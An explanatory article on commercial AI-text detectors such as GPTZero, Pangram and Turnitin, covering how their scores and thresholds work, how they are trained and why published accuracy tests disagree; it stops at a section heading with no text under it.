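# Commercial AI-text detectors: how reliable they are, why they catch some models more than others, and what a detection rate means

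## What is an AI-text detector, and what does its score say?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. The user submits an essay, a product review or a book chapter, and the program returns a verdict, usually with a percentage. It analyzes only the finished text, not the writer's drafts or chat history. Companies began selling detectors soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and teachers, editors and researchers now act on the results.

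A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Developers train the models behind chat products in two stages. They first train on a large, general body of text to produce a *base model*, which can continue a document in almost any style but may respond to a question by adding more questions. Developers then train the base model further on instructions, worked examples and ratings to produce a *post-trained model*, which answers as an assistant would. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training one commercial model in this order, first on general data and then on tasks, tool use and demonstrations of when to refuse. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all post-trained, so the AI text that teachers and editors see normally comes from post-trained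 models. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran model output through two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, which often rated base-model text overwhelmingly human, but not text from post-trained versions of the same models.

### The products and their users

Edward Tian built the AI-text detector GPTZero over the winter break of his last year at Princeton, and the site crashed within a week as 30,000 people tried it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet*. Tian and a school friend, Alex Cui, launched it in January 2023. By October 2026 it had more than 20 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue, and Superhuman, formerly called Grammarly, had agreed to buy it. Pangram, a competing detector, lists the use of Grammarly's writing assistant among the usual causes of an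 "AI-assisted" result.

Turnitin, which many schools already used to check for plagiarism, added AI detection in early April 2023. It processed 38.5 million submissions in the first six weeks, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Copyleaks also checks for both plagiarism and AI text, and shows the results in one report. Originality.ai specializes in marketing and web content, though it also sells to schools. Pangram is smaller but grew from 2,700 monthly users in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). Pangram's home page, *AI Detector*, lists the newsletter platform Substack, the question-and-answer site Quora and the news-rating firm NewsGuard as customers.

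AI-text detectors are now common in American schools. NPR (2025) cited a nationally representative poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, in which more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used a detector during the previous school year. Some universities are less supportive. The University of Toronto discourages its staff from using any AI detector, according to *Finding ChatGPT* (2024), the university's article about Cui, a graduate who co-founded GPTZero.

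Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not screen manuscripts with a detector, but he thinks some of the tools could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings themselves. He told NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that the magazine's monthly submissions doubled from about 1,100 between 2021 and February 2023, and that the increase forced it to close its submission portal temporarily.

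### Thresholds and error rates

A detector gives a text a numerical score and calls the text AI if the score is at or above a *threshold*. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) gives the cut-offs for that version of the detector, released in May 2026, which scores texts from 0 to 1. It labels a text human up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted from there to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted from 0.5 to 0.75, and AI from 0.75 upwards. The effective threshold therefore depends on the user, even within one product. A magazine that refuses any AI involvement is in practice using a threshold of 0.25, while one that objects only to wholly generated text is using 0.75.

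Wherever the threshold sits, a detector can make two kinds of error. Suppose a tester submits 100 texts by people and 100 by language models, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human texts | 2 | 98 |
| 100 AI texts | 90 | 10 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of human texts that the detector flags, here 2%. The *detection rate* is the share of AI texts that it flags, here 90%, and the *miss rate* is the remaining 10%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) calls the miss rate the "false negative rate", and other papers call the detection rate "recall" or the "true positive rate".

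The detection rate uses only the bottom row of the table. A program that flagged every text would have a detection rate of 100%, but it would be worthless because its false positive rate would also be 100%. The two rates also rise and fall together. With the same detector and the same 200 texts, raising the threshold might eliminate the two false positives but lower the detection rate to 75%. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an institution first decide how many errors of one kind it can tolerate, then compare detectors under that limit. One strict limit in their study allows at most five false positives per 1,000 human texts.

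Most users never choose a threshold, so the vendor's choice stands, and some vendors deliberately favour "human" verdicts. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, explain that the company converts low-confidence AI and mixed results into human ones because few users will set their own threshold and a false allegation can do a writer real harm. A "human" verdict from GPTZero is therefore a weaker finding than an "AI" verdict, since it covers both texts that looked human and texts for which the evidence was too weak to report. Turnitin's guide for instructors, *Using the AI Writing Report*, explains that results between 1% and 19% appear only as an asterisk, with no figure or highlighting, because false positives are more common at low percentages.

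Many detectors also have a *mixed label* for documents that are part human and part AI. If the detector had labeled 15 of the 90 flagged AI texts in the table "mixed", testers could correctly report a detection rate of either 90% or 75%, depending on whether they counted mixed labels as detections.

### What the user sees

GPTZero's result opens with a sentence such as "We are highly confident this text was AI-generated." It then lists probabilities for human, mixed and AI that add up to 100%, followed by the document's sentences with highlighting. In the sample result in Pangram's *Inference API*, its documentation for programmers, the overall label is "Mixed", and the text is 0.70 AI-generated, 0.20 AI-assisted and 0.10 human. Each segment also has its own label, score and confidence level. Turnitin gives instructors a single percentage and highlights the suspect passages in blue.

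Detectors define their confidence levels differently. GPTZero tunes its "high" category so that the average error rate is below 1% on an internal test set, though the rate is slightly higher for some kinds of document, according to Adam's *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*. Pangram 4 also reports high, medium or low confidence, based on how concentrated the model's internal probabilities are on one answer. According to the model card, quoted in eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, this "is not a calibrated probability estimate". If an estimate is calibrated, the verdict should be right for 79% of the documents that get a score of 79%.

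GPTZero tries to calibrate its scores, with partial success. On an internal benchmark of 27,000 samples, Adam and colleagues found that the detector's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 7.4 percentage points before they adjusted the output and 7.0 after. The difference between a score of 92% and one of 97% is therefore probably not meaningful.

Highlighting is also easy to misread. For each sentence, GPTZero computes the probability that a model wrote it and the effect of its presence on the verdict for the whole document. A sentence can strongly affect the verdict without being especially likely to be AI-written. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) reports a few informal trials with Pangram in which unchanged sentences fell into segments with different labels after the surrounding text changed. The trials tested only one detector, kept incomplete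 records of the inputs and give no error rate, but they do show that a passage's highlighting reflects its context as well as its wording.

### What "50% AI" can mean

A score of 50% AI on a ten-paragraph essay can mean two things. It may be the probability that a model wrote the whole essay, in which case the result is inconclusive. Or it may be the proportion of the essay that is AI-written, in which case the detector has firmly attributed five of the ten paragraphs to a model. A teacher should respond to these very differently. Adam and colleagues give this ambiguity as a reason for GPTZero's separate mixed class. With three classes, an essay that is half human and half AI can get a high probability of "mixed", so a 50% score no longer has to represent both uncertainty and a mixture.

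The percentage means different things in different products. GPTZero's is a probability for the document as a whole, so "100% AI" does not mean that a model wrote every sentence. Originality.ai's is also a confidence, so "60% Original" does not mean that a person wrote 60% of the words. Pangram's headline figure is the proportion of the text that looks AI-written. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) gives the example of a ten-page paper with a score of 30%, in which roughly three pages show patterns typical of a language model.

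Turnitin's score is also a proportion, but only of what the company calls qualifying text, meaning prose sentences in paragraphs. The score excludes tables, bullet points, code, poetry and annotated bibliographies, and a submission needs at least 300 words of prose to get one. If half of a lab report consists of tables, a score of 50% refers to about a quarter of the document.

The meaning of Pangram's percentage changed within about a year. In February 2025 the company's chief executive, Spero (2025), told teachers in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* that a score of 99% was a measure of confidence that AI had produced some portion of the text. In December 2025 Pangram (2025) introduced version 3.0, which has four labels ranging from fully human-written to fully AI-generated, and by March 2026 the company was explaining the headline percentage as a share of the document.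 Pangram also scores each segment on a scale of AI involvement, where 0.5 marks the border between light and moderate assistance. The segment score is neither a probability nor a proportion. Readers therefore need the product's name and version to interpret a percentage in an old email or news story.

### What people conclude from the results

People most often use detectors to decide who wrote a particular text. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that she wrote a sample entirely without AI, but a prospective client rejected it after several detectors flagged it. The client confirmed the screening but said it had based its decision on experience and fit. In a school case that NPR covered in 2025, a teacher suspected a student of using AI but dropped the suspicion after a meeting. The vendors advise against treating a score as proof. Turnitin warns that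 its result should not be the only basis for action against a student, and GPTZero recommends using its result as "a conversation starter". Such cases require drawing a conclusion about one person's text from error rates, which describe large numbers of texts.

Researchers more often want to know how much AI writing a whole collection contains. Such studies don't accuse anyone, so some errors are tolerable if the researcher can estimate how many there are. But the result depends on the counting rule as well as the detector. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) applied Pangram to 32,516 reports that financial analysts issued in 2023 and 2024, and found measurable AI content in 105 of them, or about 0.3%. Only 29 of those fell into the top category, so counting that category alone would have given less than 0.1%. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used Pangram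 3.3 to score each book by the percentage of its text segments with any label other than human, and counted a book above 25% as having substantial AI text.

A stronger inference is that a model writes like a person if detectors seldom flag its text. Xu and colleagues use detector verdicts to measure "human-likeness", and show that a base model trained to paraphrase can raise the human-likeness score of AI text by rewriting it repeatedly. But they are wary of this measure because they think current detectors respond more to traces of post-training and to local context than to any general mark of machine writing. A model without those traces could therefore escape detection and still write nothing like a person.

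## How does a detector reach its verdict?

AI-text detectors follow two main designs. A statistical detector runs the text through an existing language model and calculates how predictable each word was. A trained classifier is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers tune those numbers on texts labeled as human or AI until the program's output separates the two. The first GPTZero was a statistical detector, but GPTZero and Pangram now both sell trained classifiers.

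### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model's next-word probabilities also allow it to score a text that it did not write. The detector feeds the text to the model from left to right and records, at each point, the probability of the word that actually follows. *Perplexity* combines those probabilities into one number. If a text has N tokens (words or word fragments) with probabilities p1 to pN, then

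log-perplexity = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) ÷ N

and the perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Predictable text has low perplexity.

Suppose a model has read the word "She" and gives these (invented) probabilities to the words that follow in two sentences:

| | put | the | kettle / trombone | on | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She put the kettle on | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 |
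| She put the trombone on | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 100 |

The natural logarithms in the first row are −3.91, −0.69, −3.91 and −0.69. Their average is about −2.3, so the log-perplexity is 2.3 and the perplexity is about 10. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely words. The word "trombone" raises the perplexity tenfold, partly because "on" is also less likely after it.

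Developers train language models by lowering this same quantity on huge amounts of text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model therefore tends to assign high probability to its own output, while people more often choose words to which it assigns low probability.

Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) defines *burstiness* as the variation of perplexity across a text. Suppose the three sentences in one paragraph have perplexities of 18, 20 and 22, and those in another have 5, 15 and 40. Both paragraphs average 20, but the second is burstier. Detectors that use burstiness treat high burstiness as a sign of a human writer. The original GPTZero used both perplexity and burstiness.

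A perplexity-based detector is likely to attribute the Declaration of Independence to AI, because the text occurs so often in training data that a model can predict it almost word for word. The detector also doesn't have the prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The word "capybara" is predictable given that request, but without it the word is unexpected in a text about astrophysics, so the detector gives the text a high perplexity, as if a person had written it.

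### How Binoculars compares two models

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, deals with the capybara by asking how surprising a text is *relative to* how surprising any text would be at that point. It uses two closely related language models and computes

score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

The numerator is the one defined above. For the denominator, the program considers every possible next word and calculates how surprising one model's predictions are, on average, under the other model's probabilities. This average doesn't depend on which word the writer actually chose next.

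Suppose at one point in the capybara story both models give "telescope" a probability of 0.5, and "paw" and "nose" 0.25 each. The surprise of a word is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0.69 for "telescope" and 1.39 for each of the others. The expected surprise is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39, or 1.04. The ratio of actual to expected surprise is about 0.7 if the next word is "telescope" and about 1.3 if it is "nose". The real score divides the average surprise over the whole text by the average expected surprise. A strange topic raises both averages, so a writer who keeps choosing the likelier words still gets a low ratio.

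Binoculars labels a text AI-written if it scores below 0.901, the threshold set by Hans and colleagues. The capybara text scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly labeled it AI-written despite its high perplexity. The method needs no examples of AI writing, only two models that divide text into tokens the same way. The standard version uses Falcon-7B, a base model, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, its post-trained version. In the 2024 tests, it caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

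The score estimates how likely a similar language model would be to produce the text, not who wrote it. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the AI range, and two of the other ten famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried also fell on the AI side. Typical human writing scores about 1. Strings of random tokens averaged about 1.35, even further from the AI range, because a trained language model would be unlikely to produce them.

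### When the scoring model is older than the writing model

A statistical detector works best when the model that scores a text resembles the model that wrote it. The developers of commercial chatbots do not release their models, so the detector uses an open model as a stand-in. Hans and colleagues suggest that Binoculars can recognize text from unrelated models because most modern models have nearly the same design and were trained on similar web data from around the same time. If so, the method should weaken as newer models differ more from the stand-in, because it will predict their word choices less well and their text will look more human to the detector. A similar problem already occurs across languages. Binoculars often classified AI text in languages such as Urdu as human, and Hans and colleagues suspect that the Falcon models it uses write those languages too poorly to predict what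 ChatGPT would write.

In GPTZero's 2026 paper, Adam and colleagues ran Binoculars with two versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on texts from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random AI text scores as more AI-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance. Binoculars reached 0.84 on essays and 0.82 on creative writing, but only 0.55 on product reviews and 0.49 on peer reviews of papers. On scientific abstracts it reached 0.40, which means the AI abstracts tended to look more human to it than the human ones.

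Adam and colleagues blame the age of the scoring models. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the same models did much better on essays than on abstracts. Abstracts are also formulaic, which may make human-written ones unusually predictable. The paper is also inconsistent about its test data, since an appendix attributes several of the sets to much older generators, such as Dolly and GPT-3.5. GPTZero benefits commercially if free alternatives are weak.

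Text that a model has only edited is even harder for these methods to detect, because most of the wording may still be the person's. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Binoculars caught 0.9% of such passages, and Fast-DetectGPT, which checks whether slightly altered versions of a text would be less probable than the original, caught 2.5%. EditLens, a trained classifier, caught 59.3%, but this was on its own test set, where it had an advantage.

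### How Pangram trains its classifier

Pangram's developers start with human writing. For the 2024 version, Emi and Spero collected about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that very few could contain AI text, and set aside 4 million of them for testing. They also needed AI texts for comparison. If they had just asked a model for a few million documents, those texts would have differed from the human ones in topic and length, and the classifier could have learned those differences instead of the ones between human and AI writing.

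The developers therefore generate *mirrors*, AI texts that each match a particular human text in topic and length. For a three-star restaurant review of 120 words, they prompt a model to write a three-star review of the same restaurant in about 120 words. For a student essay, they first prompt the model to suggest a title, then prompt it to write an essay of the same length with that title. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the human text, so that the model writes in a similar style and the pair is harder to tell apart. The developers remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the classifier would otherwise learn to look for them and little else.

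Mirrors alone were not enough. Accuracy leveled off at around 40,000 examples for each kind of text, and a training set of a million examples still did not bring it above 98%. Emi and Spero suspect that most pairs were so easy that the network soon had nothing left to learn from them. They went looking for difficult ones with a technique called *hard-negative mining*, which runs in a loop:

1. Train a classifier on human texts and their mirrors.
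2. Run it on the large pool of human texts, and sample the ones that it wrongly flags as AI.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these, and add both the human text and the mirror to the training set.
4. Train again, and repeat for as long as the classifier improves.

Without the mirrors in the third step, the developers would be adding only the wrongly flagged human texts. If those were, say, stiff encyclopedia entries, the classifier could learn that stiff encyclopedia entries are always human. Adding a mirror of each one forces it to find some other difference between human and AI text.

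On human texts that the developers had kept out of the mining, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. Most of these texts came from the same sources as the training data, so the figures are a weaker guide to results on unfamiliar kinds of writing. They also cover only false positives, which mining is meant to reduce, and not the share of AI texts that the detector misses.

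Later versions used the same method with larger networks. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) describes one built on Mistral NeMo, an open language model with about 12 billion parameters. The developers added a final layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of a text into a verdict, so the detector is a language model that outputs a classification instead of the next word.

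*Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the detector whose final layer outputs several levels of AI involvement, which the program reduces to four labels. The developers penalized false positives more heavily than misses in training and adjusted the scores afterwards, so that a false positive is five times less likely than a miss. The network can process at most 1,024 tokens at once. For a longer document, the program first scores overlapping stretches of text, then scores finer stretches wherever the result is uncertain or changes from one stretch to the next. It then combines the scored stretches into passages of whole sentences.

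The label on a sentence therefore depends partly on its neighbors, as informal trials by Las Vergnas suggested. In a November 2026 trial, Pangram 4.1 rated a published article 93% human. Passages that the article attributes to ChatGPT-4o fell in segments that Pangram labeled human with high confidence. The document was difficult to classify because it mixed those passages with references and editorial material.

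To study what the network learns, Pangram's developers also trained very simple classifiers on the internal state of Pangram 3.3.2 at every second layer (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026, *Seeing in Pangram Space*). After the second layer, the classifier could tell human from AI text with 83% accuracy. They find this unsurprising, since a program that merely counts words often does fairly well at the task. By layer 24 the accuracy was 100%, though on only about 100 test documents.

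A simple classifier could also use Pangram's internal state to identify which of six model families wrote an AI text, with up to 91% accuracy, although Pangram had received no labels for model family in training. The pattern was weaker in version 3.2, so learning to detect AI text doesn't inevitably produce it. But it shows that the network doesn't represent all AI text the same way, and that a detector can pick up traces specific to particular developers.

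### GPTZero's current system

GPTZero is now a neural network trained on labeled examples, according to Adam and colleagues, who treat perplexity-based tools as competitors. Its first version used perplexity and burstiness, and many descriptions still present it that way. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) grouped it with "score-based" detectors for that reason. Pangram does not use perplexity or burstiness either. The argument that GPTZero must flag the Constitution, or plain prose, because such text is predictable therefore needs a new test on the current version. A trained network might still respond to predictability, but it is not explicitly built to do so.

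GPTZero's network first sorts a document into human, AI or mixed. It then divides the AI class into pure AI text, AI text that a model has paraphrased, and "polished" text, which a person wrote and a model then improved. An essay that a student wrote and a chatbot polished therefore belongs to the AI class. If the network's confidence in the subclass is low, GPTZero reports only the main class.

To decide which polished texts to use for training, the developers count the character changes needed to turn each original into its polished version. They discard pairs that are too similar or too different. Nearly unchanged texts labeled "polished" would teach the network to flag human writing, and completely rewritten ones would be hard to distinguish from texts the model wrote from scratch.

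The network gives a verdict on the document and a separate one on each sentence. During training, a number called the *loss* measures how wrong its answers are, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce it. GPTZero uses

L = Ld + αLs

where Ld is the loss on the document's class, Ls is the loss on the sentences, and α sets how much the sentences count. Suppose the network gives a mixed document a probability of 0.8 of being mixed. Its document loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If the sentence loss is 0.40 and α is 0.5 (the company keeps the real value secret), the total is 0.42. The network can lower it by improving either kind of answer, and because both come from the same internal state, training on one can help the other. Sentences have only two classes, human and AI, since the developers found no good definition of a mixed sentence.

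If a document is too long for the network, GPTZero cuts it into separate stretches, scores each one and combines the results. Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as options, but do not disclose which one the product uses. The choice could greatly change the result. If nine stretches of a report have an AI probability of 0.05 and the tenth has 0.95, the average is 0.14, the median is 0.05 and the maximum is 0.95.

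In the last step, GPTZero replaces the three probabilities for human, AI and mixed with three new ones, changing low-confidence verdicts to "human". This lowers the false positive rate without retraining the network, but the detector misses some additional AI text.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier can separate its training examples by a feature that has nothing to do with who wrote them, which researchers call *shortcut learning*. Adam and colleagues give examples from public collections of human and AI text. In one collection of scientific papers, a human text is entirely in lower case and has a space before each comma and period, as in "stored grains , food and fiber crops ." The AI text has normal capitals and spacing. In another, the human text has the same stray spaces and an emoticon, while the AI text lacks a space between two sentences.

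These quirks presumably come from how someone processed the files. A network trained on the scientific papers could get an excellent score just by looking for a space before a comma. It would then label ordinary human papers as AI-written because their commas are spaced correctly. Testing it on more texts from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

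GPTZero's developers look for such patterns with statistics and by hand before training. They also built test sets in which the same documents appear with and without bold type or lists, to check whether formatting alone changes the verdict. Pangram 3.1 ignores capitalization and spacing.

Some shortcuts are harder to remove. When Xu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for reviews without specifying a length, it wrote much longer reviews than humans did. A detector trained on these long reviews tended to classify short ChatGPT reviews as human. Requesting lengths closer to those of the human reviews largely fixed the problem.

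The style of the prompt had a similar effect. A detector trained on ChatGPT's default answers to questions did badly on answers that ChatGPT had written as if for a five-year-old, with an F1 score (which combines the two kinds of error) of 0.64. The detector trained on the simplified answers scored 0.89 on the default ones. Since these detectors made almost no mistakes on human texts, the scores imply detection rates of roughly 47% and 80%. The simplified answers were closer to the human ones, which came partly from Reddit, so the detector trained on them had fewer superficial differences to rely on.

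Xu and colleagues explain this with a geometric model in which each text is a point on a chart. The horizontal axis measures real signs of AI writing, and the vertical axis measures something irrelevant, such as length. Human texts form one cloud of points and AI texts another, and training draws a line halfway between them. If the AI cloud lies directly to the right of the human one, the line is vertical and length plays no role. If the AI cloud is also higher up, the line tilts, and short AI texts end up on the human side. Mirrors are a way to keep the two clouds level. The experiments used small networks and only ChatGPT, but the geometry applies to any classifier that learns from examples.

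### How the training mix shapes the error rates

A trained detector does not compare a text with human writing in general. It learns the difference between the human texts and the AI texts that its developers collected, and its error rates depend on how closely a new text resembles either collection. The collections vary a lot between companies:

| Kind of text | Pangram's human texts, 2024 (Emi and Spero) | GPTZero's human and AI texts, 2026 (Adam and colleagues) |
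|---|---|---|
| News | 500,000 | 16 million |
| Reviews | 15 million | 173,000 |
| Books | 7 million | not listed |
| Scientific or academic papers | 3 million | 1.25 million |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| Student writing or essays | 23,000 | 234,000 |

Student writing made up less than 1% of either collection, though schools are among the detectors' main users. Neither company trains on its collection in these exact proportions. GPTZero can give some kinds of text more weight, and it uses user complaints to decide what to collect next. But a developer can't give weight to texts it doesn't have, and Emi and Spero acknowledged that the shortage of student writing was holding their detector back.

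The AI texts used to train a detector go out of date. In May 2026 Pangram told users that its detector had recently classified some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and it released version 3.3 to catch more of it. The detection rate for those models had depended on whether Pangram had updated its detector for them, as well as on how they write. Error rates on human texts can also change between versions. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.1 flagged 3.5% of a set of 12,769 human poems as AI, while version 3.3, four months later, flagged 0.49% of a set of the same size. The model cards don't show how much of that improvement came from new training texts and how much from adjusted scores.

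Detectors can recognize text from some models that were not in their training data. In 2024, Emi and Spero tested Pangram on seven such open models, and it caught more than 99.6% of the texts from each, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. But a model that is new to a detector may still write like one the detector was trained on. Vicuna, one of the seven, was a version of Llama that its developers had trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Pangram's training data included plenty of ChatGPT text.

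Detectors have more trouble with text that is less like their training data, even when that text is of lower quality. Adam and colleagues list GPT-2 and OPT, two older and weaker models, among the possible blind spots of a detector like GPTZero. Pangram left base models out of its 2025 training data because their output is poorer and few people use them. This may help explain why Pangram so often rated base-model text as human when Xu, Zhong and colleagues tested it in 2026, although they used a later version whose full training mix is not public.

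## How is a detector's accuracy tested, and why do tests disagree?

To test a detector, someone collects texts of known origin, runs the detector on them and counts the errors. Results for the same product can differ widely. Pangram advertised 99.98% accuracy on AI text when it introduced version 3.0, according to a list of vendor claims in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). In *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui of GPTZero found that Pangram 3.2 caught 95.66% of AI texts and GPTZero's own detector caught 99.60%. Pangram would miss about one AI text in 5,000 by its own figure and one in 23 by GPTZero's.

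### Why plain accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so it depends on the mix of texts in the test. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Its accuracy is 82% on a test with 900 AI texts and 100 human texts, but 97% on a test with 100 AI texts and 900 human texts. A program that labeled every text human would get 90% on the second test.

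An accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. If half the texts in a test are human, a detector with 95% accuracy could catch every AI text but flag 10% of the human texts, or flag no human texts but miss 10% of the AI texts. A school could tolerate missing some AI texts, but not falsely accusing students.

In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily (2026) wants vendors to report false positive and false negative rates together. She criticizes Pangram for publishing one case study with only AI texts and another with only human texts. In the first, Pangram 4 caught 998 of 1,000 outputs from Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the second, the same version flagged none of 25,996 student essays. A reader can put these results side by side, but they come from different kinds of writing, and neither gives the detection rate for AI-written student essays.

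### AUROC, Youden thresholds and policy caps

Testers handle the threshold in several ways. Suppose a detector gives five human texts scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.04, and four AI texts scores of 0.03, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

The AUROC ignores the threshold and looks only at the ranking. There are 20 ways to pair one of these AI texts with one of the human texts, and the AI text has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.95. (A tie would count as half.) The error rates, however, depend on where the threshold is:

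| Threshold | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 50 points |
| 0.1 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 75 points |
| 0.03 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 80 points |

The *Youden threshold*, here 0.03, is the one that maximizes the difference in the last column. Choosing it gives equal weight to a percentage point of false positives and a percentage point of misses. A tester who considers false accusations worse can instead fix the false positive rate and report how much AI text the detector catches. With no false positives allowed, this detector catches at most 75% of AI text.

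Jabarian and Imas call such a limit a *policy cap*. Unlike a score of 0.5, the cap means the same thing for every product. To find the threshold that keeps a detector within the cap, an institution needs a sample of writing it knows is human, such as essays written before ChatGPT.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless at any acceptable threshold. In tests by Adam and colleagues, the open detector Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.74 on creative writing but caught only 21.6% of the AI texts when false positives were limited to 1%. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2025) tested seven open detectors on unfamiliar models and kinds of text, and at the same 1% limit the detection rate sometimes fell to zero. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks AI texts above human ones across all thresholds, including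 those that would flag a large share of human writers.

### The Chicago study

Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, published the best-known outside comparison of commercial detectors in 2025. They collected 1,992 human passages: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Average length ranged from 80 words for the Amazon reviews to 967 for the novel excerpts. For each passage, they asked GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each to write an original text on the same topic and about the same length. They then ran all 9,960 human and AI passages through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model.

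With the threshold at 0.5 for every detector, the error rates were:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

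The RoBERTa classifier had the lowest miss rates for two of the four models, but only because it labeled nearly every text as AI-written. OpenAI had trained it on text from GPT-2, a much older model.

Pangram flagged none of the human passages, but GPTZero missed fewer AI passages from three of the four models. Pangram's own summary of the research, *Third-Party Pangram Evaluations* (Akinode, 2025), obscures this by quoting the sentence "Pangram dominates the other detectors across all thresholds" as a general result, when in the study it refers only to false positives. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* reports Pangram's AUROC as an "accuracy" of 100% for most models and kinds of writing. However, an AUROC of 1 means that some threshold would perfectly separate the human and AI passages tested, and the detector may not use that threshold.

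Jabarian and Imas also computed a Youden threshold for each detector in each genre. At these thresholds, Pangram flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of any model's passages. The corresponding maximums were 2.2% and 4.5% for Originality.ai, and 2.4% and 7% for GPTZero. All of them came from the two kinds of review, which were also the shortest texts.

Under a policy cap of 0.5% false positives, Pangram missed no more than 0.35% of any model's passages, while GPTZero missed 100%. The cap allows only nine false positives, and GPTZero flagged about 14 human passages whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, because its scores were almost all-or-nothing. No threshold would remove just a few of the 14, so GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With the cap at 1%, its miss rates fell to between 0.2% and 2.9%. For GPTZero, the study's claim that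 only Pangram can satisfy a strict cap therefore depends on about five human passages.

GPTZero's all-or-nothing scores also explain why it had a lower AUROC than Originality.ai, even though Originality.ai missed many more texts at a threshold of 0.5. If a detector gives only two different scores, its AUROC is the average of its detection rate and the share of human texts that it passes. For novel excerpts, GPTZero detected 96.8% of those by Claude Opus 4 and passed about 99.6% of the human ones. The average is 98.2%, and its AUROC was 0.9815. Originality.ai gave a wider range of scores, so it could rank texts more finely.

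The number of human passages in a test limits how precisely it can measure a detector's false positive rate. If a detector flags none of *n* human passages, its false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, which is 0.15% for 1,992 passages. Jabarian and Imas also tried capping the false positive rate at 0.01%, but a single false positive in their sample is already 0.05%, so they could not measure a difference at that level.

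The novels make up half of the sample and may have been unusually easy to classify. Some of the human excerpts have no full stops, so the formula that estimates reading difficulty from sentence length put them at grade 45 on average, while the AI versions were at grade 8 to 10. A detector could separate many of these pairs even if it were poor at recognizing how people write today. The AI passages also came from one simple prompt, with no human editing, so the results apply to wholly generated text.

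### Why Originality.ai missed so much of Claude Opus 4

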